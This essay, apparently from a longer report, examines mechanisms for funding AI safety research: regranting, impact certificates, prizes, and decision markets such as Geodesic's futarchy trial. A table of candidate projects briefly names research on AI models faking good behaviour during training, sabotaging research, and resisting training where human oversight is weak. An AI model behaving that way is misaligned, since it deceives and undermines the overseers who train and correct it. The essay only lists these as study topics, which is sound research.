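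Four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, its first funding in August 2023, a total of $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculated that if the early grants had been an investment, they would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost.

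The grant appears in a fundraising appeal, on a list of successes that Manifund chose afterwards. To find candidates, Manifund asked the AI model Claude to rank the grants in retrospect, then used the top five and number eight. Any programme that makes enough grants will have a few that later look brilliant, even if it picks at random. A programme without a success like Timaeus would also be less likely to publish a list, so a donor who compares such lists will overestimate how well regranting works.

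But choosing the successes in hindsight doesn't by itself refute the claim about the whole budget, because the $5.2 million includes the failures. The $7.6 million would exceed it even if every other grant had achieved nothing. The $7.6 million is the weaker part of the claim. Timaeus can't sell shares in its research, and the figure measures how much another funder was willing to spend, not what anyone discovered. If Coefficient paid too much, the early grants would look even better by this measure.

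It is also hard to know what would have happened without the regrants. If another funder had supported Timaeus three months later, the regrantors would deserve credit for those three months, not for everything Timaeus did afterwards. Apollo Research, another success on the list, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when the regrantors gave it $335,000. Manifund acknowledges that this makes Apollo a less exciting example.

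A fairer test would follow every grant a regrantor makes and compare the results with what other funders achieved with similar sums in the same year. Manifund has done part of this by publishing a dashboard of all its regrants, good and bad. But a regrantor who makes five or ten grants a year will take a long time to show that they are skilled and not just lucky.

### Budgets and funge

A delegated budget is much like a control market. In both, someone controls a resource for a while, and how much they control next depends on how others judge their use of it. For the more ambitious version of its 2026 programme, Manifund proposed starting 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each. Its regrantors can get top-ups if they make exciting grants. As with funge, they can't spend their balance on themselves, so it is worth something to them only if they want to make more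 grants.

The big difference is that a funder chooses the regrantors, instead of having them bid, and can stop funding one at any time. At the AI safety institute, D was a poor manager but kept control for half a year because D had enough funge to outbid A. A funder who thought D was a poor manager could decline to renew D's budget. E, who bought funge to steer the research, could buy another regrantor's budget only if the funder agreed.

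Without bids, though, a newcomer can't get in by offering more. N could borrow funge, outbid A and prove the team capable of better work, but a would-be regrantor must first persuade a funder, which is easier for people who already know one. There is also no price, so nobody learns how much the runner-up thought they could achieve with the same money.

Another difference is that stakeholders in a control market rate what an actor has done, while a direct grantor on Lightcone Commons is automatically repaid if the next round funds the same project, which could happen before the project has produced anything. This rewards grantors for guessing what the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs a project that nobody else understands may be right and still run out of money, even though finding such projects is one of the main reasons to give grantors budgets. Funders can correct this by topping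 up the grantor's budget when the project succeeds years later, if they remember who funded it at the start.

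## Can early backers be paid when research turns out well?

Impact certificates give a project's early backers a tradable claim to the credit and to any later reward, so nobody has to remember who they were. A retroactive funder waits until the results are in, then rewards the backers by buying their claims.

Investors, rather than the foundation, then choose which projects to fund. *Impact Markets*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this makes the foundation's job much easier. Predicting which projects will work is hard, but anyone can now see that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't.

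### Selling shares in a result

Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 to spend six months working on a way to detect whether an AI model is lying. A foundation has promised $500,000 for a method that works.

1. The researcher writes down what the project is and who owns the credit for it, and divides the claim into 100 shares.
2. Investors think the project has a 10% chance of success, so they value all 100 shares at 10% × $500,000 = $50,000, or $500 each.
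3. The researcher sells 60 shares for $30,000 and keeps 40.
4. The researcher does the work.
5. If the method works, the foundation buys every share. The investors get $300,000 and the researcher gets $200,000. If it doesn't work, the foundation pays nothing and the investors lose their $30,000.

The description in the first step must be precise, or the researcher could sell the same work twice under two names. Some supporters of certificates want a public register to help detect such double sales.

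At a 10% chance, investors could put in at most $50,000 without expecting to lose money, and in practice they would put in less. If the reward takes three years to arrive and they could earn 8% a year elsewhere, the shares are worth $50,000/1.08³, or about $39,700. If they also see a one in five chance that the foundation will change its mind or run out of money, that falls to about $31,800. The researcher then has to sell 95 shares to raise the $30,000. A project that cost $35,000 would get no investors, even though the foundation's promise is worth $50,000 before accounting for the delay and the risk of nonpayment.

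Investors may also dislike losing everything nine times out of ten. They can back several projects, but if they back ten, there is still a 35% chance that all ten fail. To get that chance below 1%, they would have to back 44 projects, more than twice as many as investors have funded in any of Manifund's trials.

The shares give investors no say over the work. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* describes them as a stake in the project's possible future prize winnings. *Certificates of Impact* says that whoever buys a finished project's certificate gets the right to claim credit for it. So E, who bought funge to steer a research team away from criticising an AI company, could buy all 100 shares and the researcher would carry on as before. Investors influence research only by choosing what to fund. Rivals in a control market can replace a researcher who is doing a bad job, but investors here can only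 try to sell their shares.

### Who keeps the gain?

When Manifund opened a market for certificates in 2024, a reader objected that foundations might gain nothing from it. Suppose a project costs $1 and is worth $10 to a foundation. With an ordinary grant, the foundation pays $1 and has $9 left. If it instead waits for the result and pays what it is worth, it spends all $10, and the investors or the researcher keep the difference.

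The organisers had instead asked funders to pay what they would have granted at the start, divided by the chance of success. For example, a fund that would have granted $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 if it succeeded. On average, this costs the same as making grants.

Investors who agree with the fund's estimate of a 50% chance of success only break even, before allowing for the delay. They make money only on projects that are more likely to succeed than the fund thinks. Rewarding investors for finding such projects seems right, though it leaves little for those with no special knowledge. After a project succeeds, the fund also has to remember how unlikely success once looked.

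Supporters expect certificates to save funders a lot of time. If it takes a day to check the team behind a proposed conference, and one conference in five goes well, an ordinary funder spends five days for each success. A retroactive funder skips those checks, but investors still have to do them, and three investors who each check all five teams spend fifteen days between them. The market saves time only if investors already know the people involved or can check them faster than an ordinary funder could.

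### The first certificates

The idea comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in *Certificates of impact* (2014) that people who want to do good should treat owning the certificate for a good deed as equivalent to doing the deed. Someone who would spend $100 to make a thing happen should then be just as willing to pay $100 to a person who has already done it. Each buyer would decide what the deed was worth.

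Christiano saw a problem with paying for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose particle physicists do research that also answers a question in cosmology. Under this system, cosmology funders would buy the certificate but get no more cosmology than if they had kept their money. Christiano guessed that this mattered less than the good that would come from cheap opportunities people were currently missing.

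A year later, Christiano and Grace, in *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, offered to buy certificates for work that people had already finished. *Impact Purchase First Round Results* (2015) reports eight submissions, including research, teaching, party planning and a donation to charity. Christiano and Katja Grace didn't try to evaluate three of them, one of which was mentoring, because it was too hard to say what the seller had contributed or what it was worth. They bought parts of two others. They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn about whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for the end of a Harry Potter fan-fiction serial. (This is the same Habryka who launched Lightcone Commons eleven years later.)

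They were spending so little on the projects that only quick evaluations were justified, and they found it hard to make these reasonably accurate. One method was to estimate how much money each project would move to effective charities, but they asked readers not to take the estimates too seriously.

By the third round, a few people were buying certificates second-hand. One paid $400 for a third of Kuhn's post, the same price Christiano and Grace had paid. Another paid $300 for the 3% of Habryka's parties that they had bought for $400. Christiano and Grace also paid $1,700 for a seventieth of the credit for organising a group in Melbourne, which values all of the credit at $119,000, while another buyer in the same round paid $200 for 0.4% of it, which values it at $50,000. With more trading, somebody could have profited from that gap until it closed.

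### Optimism pays its builders

The largest sums have come from Optimism, which runs a blockchain network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. Optimism depends on free software that nobody has much reason to pay for. In 2021, its developers and Vitalik Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, proposed rewarding this software after it had proved useful. They argued that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. In the full version of the proposal, a project could sell tokens to investors at the start, and the retroactive funder would reward the project by buying those tokens.

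Optimism set aside a fifth of its OP tokens for retroactive funding. The first round, in late 2021, paid $1 million to 58 projects. The second, in early 2023, paid 10 million OP to 195 projects. The third, in January 2024, paid 30 million OP, then worth roughly $100 million, to 501 projects, an average of about $200,000 each.

Voters in the third round had 643 projects to consider. They proposed an amount for each project they wanted to assess, and any project with at least 17 votes could get a payment based on the median proposed amount. Few people could study hundreds of software projects properly. For the fourth round, later in 2024, Optimism instead asked voters to choose measures of usefulness, such as how many people used a piece of software, and a formula turned these into payments.

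Retroactive funding can work on a large scale, at least in the sense that a funder can promise money for past work and then pay it. Optimism is an unusual funder, though, because it benefits when useful software brings more people to its network. It also paid the builders directly, which gives programmers some hope of a later reward but doesn't show that investors will cover their living costs in the meantime.

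### Eighteen forecasting projects

Manifund tried the version with investors. It grew out of Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, and its first trial, with Alexander, was for projects related to forecasting. In March 2023, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Alexander had promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results, and five judges valued them about six months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* gives the returns, including these:

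| Project | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool for deciding how much to bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 |

At the judges' prices, only the Maryland workshops made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, then decided to pay more for two projects they especially liked. This raised the total payout from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects from one to three. Chen had invested in Manifolio, judged it and helped to pay for it. Alexander called this awkward but didn't worry about it in a test.

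The investors did worse than you would think from the totals, because the founders of OPTIC and Manifolio had kept some of their own shares and earned $4,324 from them. That leaves at most $26,801 for the investors, a loss of at least 19%. They should probably have expected to lose money, since Alexander had told them he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, and they bought shares at prices that valued the projects at $45,000 altogether. Even if he had spent the full $40,000, they would have lost money as a group.

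The judges also disagreed with the investors' choices. The best-funded project got $8,000 to subsidise betting on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. It went as planned, but the judges couldn't see what it added to all the other betting there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. In an ordinary grants round, he could have asked for what it cost to build and let the grantmakers judge its value.

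The Maryland workshops had the opposite problem. Max Morawski expected about ten students and got 60, but he had sold the whole project for $300, so the entire $7,500 payment went to his investor. Alexander later invited Morawski to claim some of his other expenses.

Another project, by Devansh Mehta, was an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four of the judges offered fairly small amounts and the fifth offered $50,000. The median was $1,000. Mehta hadn't finished, so the judges had to predict how the project would turn out, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander said Mehta and his main investor could either take the $1,000 or keep the certificates and sell them once the project was over, for whatever Alexander then thought the project was worth, up to $10,000.

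Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. It had worked in the sense that he paid the investors and nobody found a loophole. But there was only one real buyer, with a fixed budget and a fixed date, so he didn't think it was much of a market.

### Later rounds

Manifund changed several rules for its next trial, the Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024. Judges made an offer for each project every month instead of once at the end. No one accepted an offer until the last month, because the offers covered only work done so far and the owners expected to do more. Manifund also added a program that would buy or sell shares at any time. This led to more trading, but prices were too high, perhaps because people who thought a project was overpriced could bet against it only if they already owned shares.

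The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects. *Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024) says that the best of them had received no money from investors at the start, so a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors.

The largest of these markets opened alongside the 2024 round of ACX Grants, Alexander's regular grants programme. He gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the rejected applicants look for investors. More than 50 did, and 12 of them raised a total of about $50,000, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying the successes a year later. Any profits had to go to charity, so an investor who doubled $100 could give away the $200 but couldn't keep it.

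Few people invested at first, so Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and later gave one of them another $5,000. This $17,000 came from a single donor and made up about a third of what the projects raised. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed themselves, but some found the shares and auctions extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being told to look for a profit.

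It was also hard to know what the funders would want to buy. Manifund had told people only to aim for the funders' goals, and the projects ranged from a public Turing test to legal work for chickens. The obviously good proposals had already received grants from Alexander. The funders were due to award their money in 2025, but Manifund's founder gave no figures for any awards in a 2026 look back at impact markets.

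A different group focused on AI safety. In 2022, it ran a prize contest in which it bought the impact of posts on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism. It wanted a small, moderated test before letting people trade certificates for anything more ambitious. It asked writers what good and bad results they could have expected before they started.

The same group's AI Safety Impact Markets had 46 projects on its site in 2023. It gave donors points rather than selling them shares. Donors earned points for giving early, giving a lot and choosing projects that turned out well, and other donors could then copy the top-ranked donors. In the group's own example, the last of three donors to give to a project ranked first because they had given the most.

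Thirty-eight donors, with $391,000 a year to give, said they were interested in using the site. A co-founder guessed that about 10% of the money would arrive. That is less than $800 for each of roughly 50 projects, which isn't enough to make most researchers change their plans. The group hoped to let people sell their points for money one day, but the legal problems were still unsolved.

### Who buys from the last buyer?

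In all of these trials, investors hoped to sell to a funder who had said in advance that they might buy. In *On Impact Certificates* (2025), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski considers what happens without such a funder. Demski starts with a simpler arrangement called a decision auction, which Caspar Oesterheld had described earlier.

Suppose an institute can work on tests for hacking or tests for deception. It auctions one share in each option, and the winning bids are $40,000 for hacking and $30,000 for deception. The institute runs the hacking project and refunds the deception bidder. Later it decides how well the project went and pays whoever holds the hacking share. Bidders lose money if they bid too much, but a bid that is too low may lead the institute to choose a worse project.

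The biggest optimist tends to win, as D did in the control market. Demski doesn't mind this much, because an institute that listened only to cautious people might never try the option and find out whether the optimist was right.

A decision auction needs someone to judge the result and pay for it. Demski points out that with an impact certificate, nobody has to hold that role permanently. A philanthropist who thinks the work was worth the price buys the certificate, and can later sell it to another who values it more. The option to resell makes the first purchase less of a commitment, which might attract people who wouldn't otherwise give. Demski imagines an industry of philanthropic investment firms, large and small.

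Demski would also like the person who did the work to get a percentage of the gain whenever a certificate is resold. At 10%, Morawski would have received $720 of the $7,200 his investor made. A commenter on Christiano's original proposal wanted to give the creator all of the gain. Under this proposal, anyone could take over a certificate by offering more than the current owner had paid. If the first buyer paid $1,000 and the next offered $1,100, the first would get $1,000 back and the creator would get the other $100. This would prevent speculative bubbles, but early buyers could never make a profit, so they would have no financial reason to look for good projects early.

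Demski remembers explaining certificates to three people in the previous year, and all three were sceptical. They wanted to know where the value came from, and whether investors were just hoping for "a bigger sucker to come along". Demski replies that people buy things for many reasons besides making money, and that someone who cares about malaria might reasonably want to own part of the effort against it. But a lot of people would have to start thinking this way before there was much of a market.

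Early backers haven't been paid this way so far. Manifund's earlier markets had very little trading after the first investors bought their shares, and the resales in 2015 came to $700. Manifund's founder has suggested, apparently as a joke, that the final buyer will probably be God or a future superintelligence that shares our values, which would make it hard for investors to predict when they would be paid.

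Demski also sees a bias towards optimism in the certificates. A certificate can't be worth less than nothing, even if the project does more harm than good, so investors may pay too little attention to the risks.

### Prizes and promises to buy

Funders can pay for results without certificates. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft that could carry three people to space twice within two weeks. The 26 competing teams had together spent more than $100 million by the time one of them won in 2004.

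The donor got $10 of effort for every dollar, but the average team spent almost $4 million for an average return of about $385,000. The teams must have also wanted something else, such as fame, a business selling space flights or the chance to build a spaceship. People who work on AI safety often care about more than money too, but few of them can spend ten times what they expect to win. Selling shares would help only if the prize were large enough to repay the investors.

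Sometimes nobody wins a prize. In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a self-driving car that could cross 142 miles of desert, and every entrant broke down or crashed. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. The Google Lunar XPRIZE expired without a winner after its teams had invested more than $420 million.

An advance purchase commitment pays for many copies of a result instead of rewarding the first team to achieve it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers received for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, if the manufacturers met certain standards. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. Since 2022, a group called Frontier has used the same approach for carbon removal, with $925 million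 to spend by 2030.

An entry in a 2026 essay competition about how to spend the money coming into AI safety proposed a prize of at least $100 million for reaching a difficult, clearly defined goal in safety research. It also proposed bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for work such as reproducing a paper's main result, and a purchase commitment for products such as auditing services and tools for understanding how AI models work. Under the commitment, donors would pay part of the price when AI companies used a product that met a set standard.

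Suppose donors promise $20,000 towards each of the first 100 audits that meet a published standard. A company that can do an audit for $15,000 would make at least $5,000 on each, or $500,000 if it did all 100, so it could afford to spend up to that much on developing its method. It wouldn't have to guess whether a foundation will like the work in three years.

But the donors have to write the standard before anyone has built the product. They could do this for vaccines because doctors already knew how to tell whether one worked. A retroactive funder can reward something that nobody thought to ask for, but investors then can't be sure what will count as a success, which made the 2024 market so hard to invest in.

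### Shares in an ordinary company

By 2026, enthusiasm for impact markets had faded. Manifund's founder offered to run a session on their future at a conference where Christiano, Alexander and Habryka were all speaking, but nobody signed up.

Manifund had planned to prove the idea with small trials and then expand. The founder now thinks this was a mistake, because the complications aren't worth it for so little money. A $30,000 trial still needs a legal structure, a website, a panel of judges, and investors who can judge early projects, which few can. Manifund also had nothing to do for the first six months except wait for results. During that time a donor wanted to fund regranting, which soon became a much larger part of Manifund's work. The founder is somewhat hopeful that AI will make it cheaper to work out what an unusual project is worth.

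Founders can get many of the same benefits by starting an ordinary company. A small safety fund buys shares at the beginning. If the work goes well, a large foundation pays the company a prize, becomes a customer, or buys shares at a higher price and lets the early investors sell theirs. Lawyers and courts already know how to deal with these arrangements. The regrantors who first funded Timaeus had nothing to sell when Coefficient Giving made its much larger grant, but they might have had shares to sell if Timaeus had been a company.

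Company shares usually come with votes as well. Unlike certificates, they would give backers a way to remove a bad manager, but they would also give someone like E a way to gain control. Founders can keep control by selling shares without votes, if investors will accept them.

People disagree about whether charitable funders should buy shares at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* notes that companies can already go to venture capitalists. If they say yes, the company doesn't need a donor, and if they say no, the donor should wonder what the experts have noticed. This objection is weaker for safety research, since venture capitalists may turn down a company whose work would be useful to everyone but would never make much money.

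Many of the best-known safety organisations, including MATS and the model-testing group METR, are nonprofits, so they can't sell shares. Manifund still wants something like certificates for them. It plans to start with pretend money and publish its estimates of what different organisations and funds have achieved, hoping that donors come to trust the estimates. Its founder still thinks markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy once there are billions of dollars to give away.

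## Can prediction markets choose research projects?

Impact certificates reward a good project's backers after it succeeds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use people's predictions earlier, to decide which project should go ahead. He described them in a 1999 article, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, and soon began calling their use in government "futarchy". Under futarchy, voters would choose goals, and bets would determine which policies were considered most likely to achieve them.

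Suppose the AI safety institute can fund tests for hacking or tests for deception, but not both. It will count the project as a success if an AI company adopts the tests within a year.

1. The institute opens a market on each project. A share pays $1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.
2. People trade. If hacking shares sell for 60 cents and deception shares for 80 cents, traders put the chances of success at roughly 60% and 80%.
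3. On a date announced in advance, the institute chooses the project with the higher price, which is deception.
4. It cancels every trade in hacking shares and returns the money.
5. A year later, it pays whoever holds deception shares if the project has succeeded.

In Demski's decision auction, the most optimistic bidder tends to set the price. Here, people can also bet against a project they think is overrated.

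Hanson suggested this method for foreign aid in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) wrote up. An aid organisation could open markets on how much each of several projects, such as one to purify water, would reduce deaths in a region. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but research has no obvious outcome that is as easy to measure.

### Nine proposals for three places

In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic tried a decision market on proposals for research projects it would mentor in MARS 4.0. MARS is a training programme for new AI safety researchers, based in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) listed nine proposals in three groups, with one group for each mentor or pair of mentors. After about two weeks of trading, Geodesic chose one proposal from each group.

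| Mentors | Chosen | Not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron Tice | Whether a model that fakes good behaviour throughout training keeps its original goals | Whether the order of training stages affects how openly a model reasons; training models not to sabotage research |
| Puria Radmard and Shi Feng | Whether language models can monitor their own internal predictions | Whether models really recognise themselves or only their own writing style |
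| Lennie Wells | Whether models learn which tasks humans oversee well, and resist applying their training to other tasks | How best to prompt a model to detect research sabotage; a public dataset of safety research tasks; using language models to predict other models' abilities |

Anyone could trade on Manifold, where people bet play money. Each project had five markets, one for each of these outcomes:

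- a post on LessWrong within six months that gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is such a post
- a research paper online within nine months
- acceptance at one of three top machine learning conferences, if there is a paper
- at least ten citations within a year, if there is a paper

Geodesic ranked the projects by the average of the five forecasts. Bolton Bailey, a trader, noticed that this could put a risky project above one more likely to succeed. For example, a safe project might have an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance at a top conference and a 50% chance of ten citations. Those three forecasts average 60%. A riskier project might have only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but if it did, the paper would be certain to be accepted and to get ten citations. Its forecasts average 73%, so it ranks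 higher, although the safe project is twice as likely to get a paper into a top conference (40% against 20%). Geodesic agreed that this was a bit silly but wanted a rule that people could check at a glance. It also thought such a case was unlikely, because it expected most teams to produce a paper.

Geodesic announced its choices without giving the final prices, the number of traders or the amounts they bet, so the announcement doesn't show whether a winner was far ahead or whether a few people decided the result.

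The research began on 1 December 2025. JasonB, who announced the choices for Geodesic, had reported no outcomes by May 2026. The deadlines for a post and a paper have since passed, but a paper that went online in August 2026 has until August 2027 to reach its ten citations.

Geodesic cancelled the bets on the six projects it rejected, so even complete results would settle only 15 of the 45 markets. The rejected projects might have done better even if all three chosen ones do well. Geodesic could have learned more by picking some projects at random and comparing them with the traders' favourites, but with only three places it would have needed many more rounds.

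### A high price for the worse project

A project's price shows how well traders expect it to do *if the institute chooses it*. That expectation can differ from the effect of choosing it.

Suppose the deception project has a 60% chance of success. The hacking project has an 80% chance if its lead engineer stays and a 20% chance if she leaves. Traders think she is equally likely to stay or leave, so they put its overall chance at 50%. But the institute's director knows what the engineer has decided, and will choose the hacking project only if she is staying.

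Traders can infer that their bets on the hacking project will count only if the engineer stays, so they pay 80 cents a share. A donor who compares this with 60 cents for the deception project would think hacking was the better choice. If the donor then insists on hacking whether or not she stays, its chance of success is only 50%.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight writes the two quantities as P(A|B), the chance of A if you observe B, and P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if you make B happen. In the example, they are 80% and 50%. Medical statistics have the same problem. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself does little.

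The institute could try to avoid this by letting prices alone decide. Dynomight argues that this doesn't work either, and gives an example with two coins. An ordinary coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trick coin lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 a share if it lands heads, and cancel the bets on the other coin.

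The ordinary coin is slightly better, but the trick coin is a better bet. If it always lands tails, somebody may find out before the market closes. The price would then collapse, and everyone who had bought shares would get their money back. If q is the chance that the truth comes out in time, a share in the trick coin is worth

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − q))

At q = 10%, this is about 61.5 cents, which is already more than the ordinary coin's 60.

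Bailey ran this as a real market on Manifold and promised to reveal the truth about the trick coin 24 hours before the close. Traders bid the trick coin up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter. They were right to buy it because q was 100%, so buyers would either win or get a refund.

Hanson replied that this distortion occurs only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody makes the decision after that. In Bailey's market the early prices were misleading, but by the time it closed everyone knew which coin was better. If traders know exactly when the market will close, q falls to zero just before then, and the trick coin's price should fall to 59 cents.

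Dynomight described a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth comes out, so q is 50%. The trick coin is then worth about 74 cents until the market closes, and would beat even an ordinary coin that landed heads 70% of the time. Hanson agreed that these prices are badly biased. He proposed holding a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

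Hanson's reply seems good enough for most research funders, who can announce a deadline and keep to it. It doesn't solve the problem of the director who knows about the engineer. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends publishing what the decision makers know or letting them trade, and his diagrams suggest that the bias rarely changes which option looks best.

### Why honest prices need some random choices

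A trader can also gain by lying, even if nobody is hiding anything. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues give an example that works equally well with the institute's projects.

Hacking shares trade at 60 cents and deception shares at 80 cents. A trader agrees that deception has an 80% chance of success but knows that hacking has a 70% chance. They buy 1,000 hacking shares at an average of 65 cents, which pushes the price up to 70. They expect to make $50, but only if the institute chooses hacking, and deception still has the higher price. So just before the close, they sell deception shares until the price drops to 69 cents. The institute now chooses hacking and cancels the deception trades, so the trader loses nothing by selling below their own estimate. The institute gets a project with a 70% chance of success instead of one with an 80%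 chance.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reliably reward honesty if and only if every option has some chance of being selected. If two traders disagree only about a project that the institute will certainly reject, nothing that happens later can show which of them was right, so no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to be honest. Dynomight used similar reasoning to show that changing the payouts can't fix the coin market.

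The solution is to choose at random some of the time and scale up gains and losses on unlikely choices. Suppose the institute picks the project with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It divides all gains and losses by the probability of the choice it made, so it multiplies them by 20 after a 5% choice and by about 1.05 after a 95% choice. The trader now expects to make $50 on the hacking project even if its price is lower, because 5% × 20 × $50 = $50. Pushing down the price of the deception project gains them nothing, and those trades can lose money.

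This lowers the institute's average chance of success by only half a percentage point, since it gives up 10 points one time in twenty. The payments are harder to accept because they can be very large. The trader spent $650 on hacking shares, so if hacking is the 5% choice and fails, they owe 20 × $650 = $13,000. If the institute reduces the chance of a random choice to 1%, the trader could owe $65,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that rare random choices also expose the organisation to large losses.

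Randomising doesn't remove every reason to lie. The proof covers one prediction at a time, so somebody who trades repeatedly might still mislead other traders and profit later. It also assumes that traders don't care which project wins.

A reader asked whether Geodesic would randomise, and Geodesic said it wouldn't need to because the projects were similar kinds of choice, prices would decide among them, and the mentors were trading too. This is a reasonable answer to Dynomight's objection, because it leaves little hidden information to distort the prices. It doesn't answer the objection from Chen and colleagues, because a trader could still have pushed down one project's price so that bets on another would count.

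Hanson has a less harmful suggestion, which is to reject about 5% of the changes that a market approves. Skipping a good change usually does less damage than making a bad one. If a research funder did this and funded the runner-up instead, the runner-up would have some chance of selection, but the other two projects in a group of four would still have none.

A funder could also ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every project. In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues consider asking a single expert which option to take. If the institute promises to pay the expert $1,000 if the recommended project succeeds, the expert has an incentive to name the project they think is most likely to succeed. But *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a proof by Oesterheld and Conitzer that this approach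 can elicit an honest estimate only for the recommended option. The institute wouldn't learn how close the runner-up was, and it would hear from only one person.

### Who would bother to trade?

Reading four research proposals takes time, and three-quarters of what a trader learns may concern projects whose bets the organiser later cancels. The organiser can subsidise the market to make the reading worthwhile, but the subsidy needed is discouragingly large.

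Under a common rule, a trader who moves a forecast from p to p′ receives b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The second amount is negative when they have raised the forecast. With b set at $1,000 and a starting forecast of 50%, the organiser can lose at most $693 on each question. A trader who correctly raises the forecast to 60% gains an average of

$1,000 × (0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8) ≈ $20

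If the project is one of four equally likely to be selected, the reward for this correction falls to $5. To offer $300 for the same correction, the organiser would have to risk about $42,000 on each question.

Play money avoids this expense, and many people trade on Manifold for fun. In another experiment there, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who locked in a move before each round and could then bet in the market to mislead them. The traders won 4–3. This is weak evidence for decision markets, because random moves would win a best-of-seven match half the time.

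In an earlier trial, traders predicted the results of one person's experiments on himself. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports that he ran two of the experiments, one on vitamin D and one on a method of timing work. He admits that drawing a conclusion from two results is very bad statistical practice.

A thin market is also easier to manipulate. An applicant who will receive $100,000 if their project wins might be willing to lose $5,000 buying its shares to raise the price. Other traders could profit by selling to them, but only if they notice in time and have enough money to push the price back down. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways for people to get their own proposals approved in markets based on a token's price, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. In that case, a market would give grantmakers more information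 but wouldn't replace them.

Geodesic's mentors had less reason to cheat because each group was certain to get one project. They also knew more than most traders about which proposals were practical, so barring them from trading would have made the prices less informative. But a mentor with a favourite could still bet play money on it with little to lose, then influence the result by working harder or asking friends for upvotes.

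### What the bets are about

One reader worried that people would exploit LessWrong's voting system if more funders used upvotes to choose research. Geodesic replied that researchers gained nothing extra from upvotes in this trial, and that it had used several measures so that no single one mattered too much. It said it would cancel any seriously manipulated market, and accepted that wider use would need better measures.

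The measures can distort the choice even if nobody cheats. Suppose one project would produce a tool that an AI company quietly uses to catch dangerous behaviour, and another would produce a popular post and a paper with 12 citations. A trader who thinks the tool matters more should still bet on the second project, because all five of Geodesic's measures reward attention or publication. Most of those measures could settle within two years. The institute could instead ask traders to predict how a panel of experts will judge the projects in five years, but experts often disagree about what research is worth, and traders would have to wait longer for their money.

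FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has tried a measure closer to usefulness. Its *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* forecasts whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented action that requires substantial resources and relies on the project's work. This would count a government institute using a new testing tool but not a passing citation. It would miss a company that uses a tool without disclosing it, and FutureSearch left out projects that the measure didn't suit, such as community spaces.

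### Can AI forecasters fill the market?

By 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as top human forecasters. Software can also read a research proposal far more cheaply than a person can, so a $5 reward might be enough.

FutureSearch applied its AI forecaster to 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money on 31 July 2026. It forecast each outcome if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount or all of it, running an average of 78 searches per proposal. Four of the results were:

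| Proposal | Outcome | Full amount | Chance with nothing | Chance with full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
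| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

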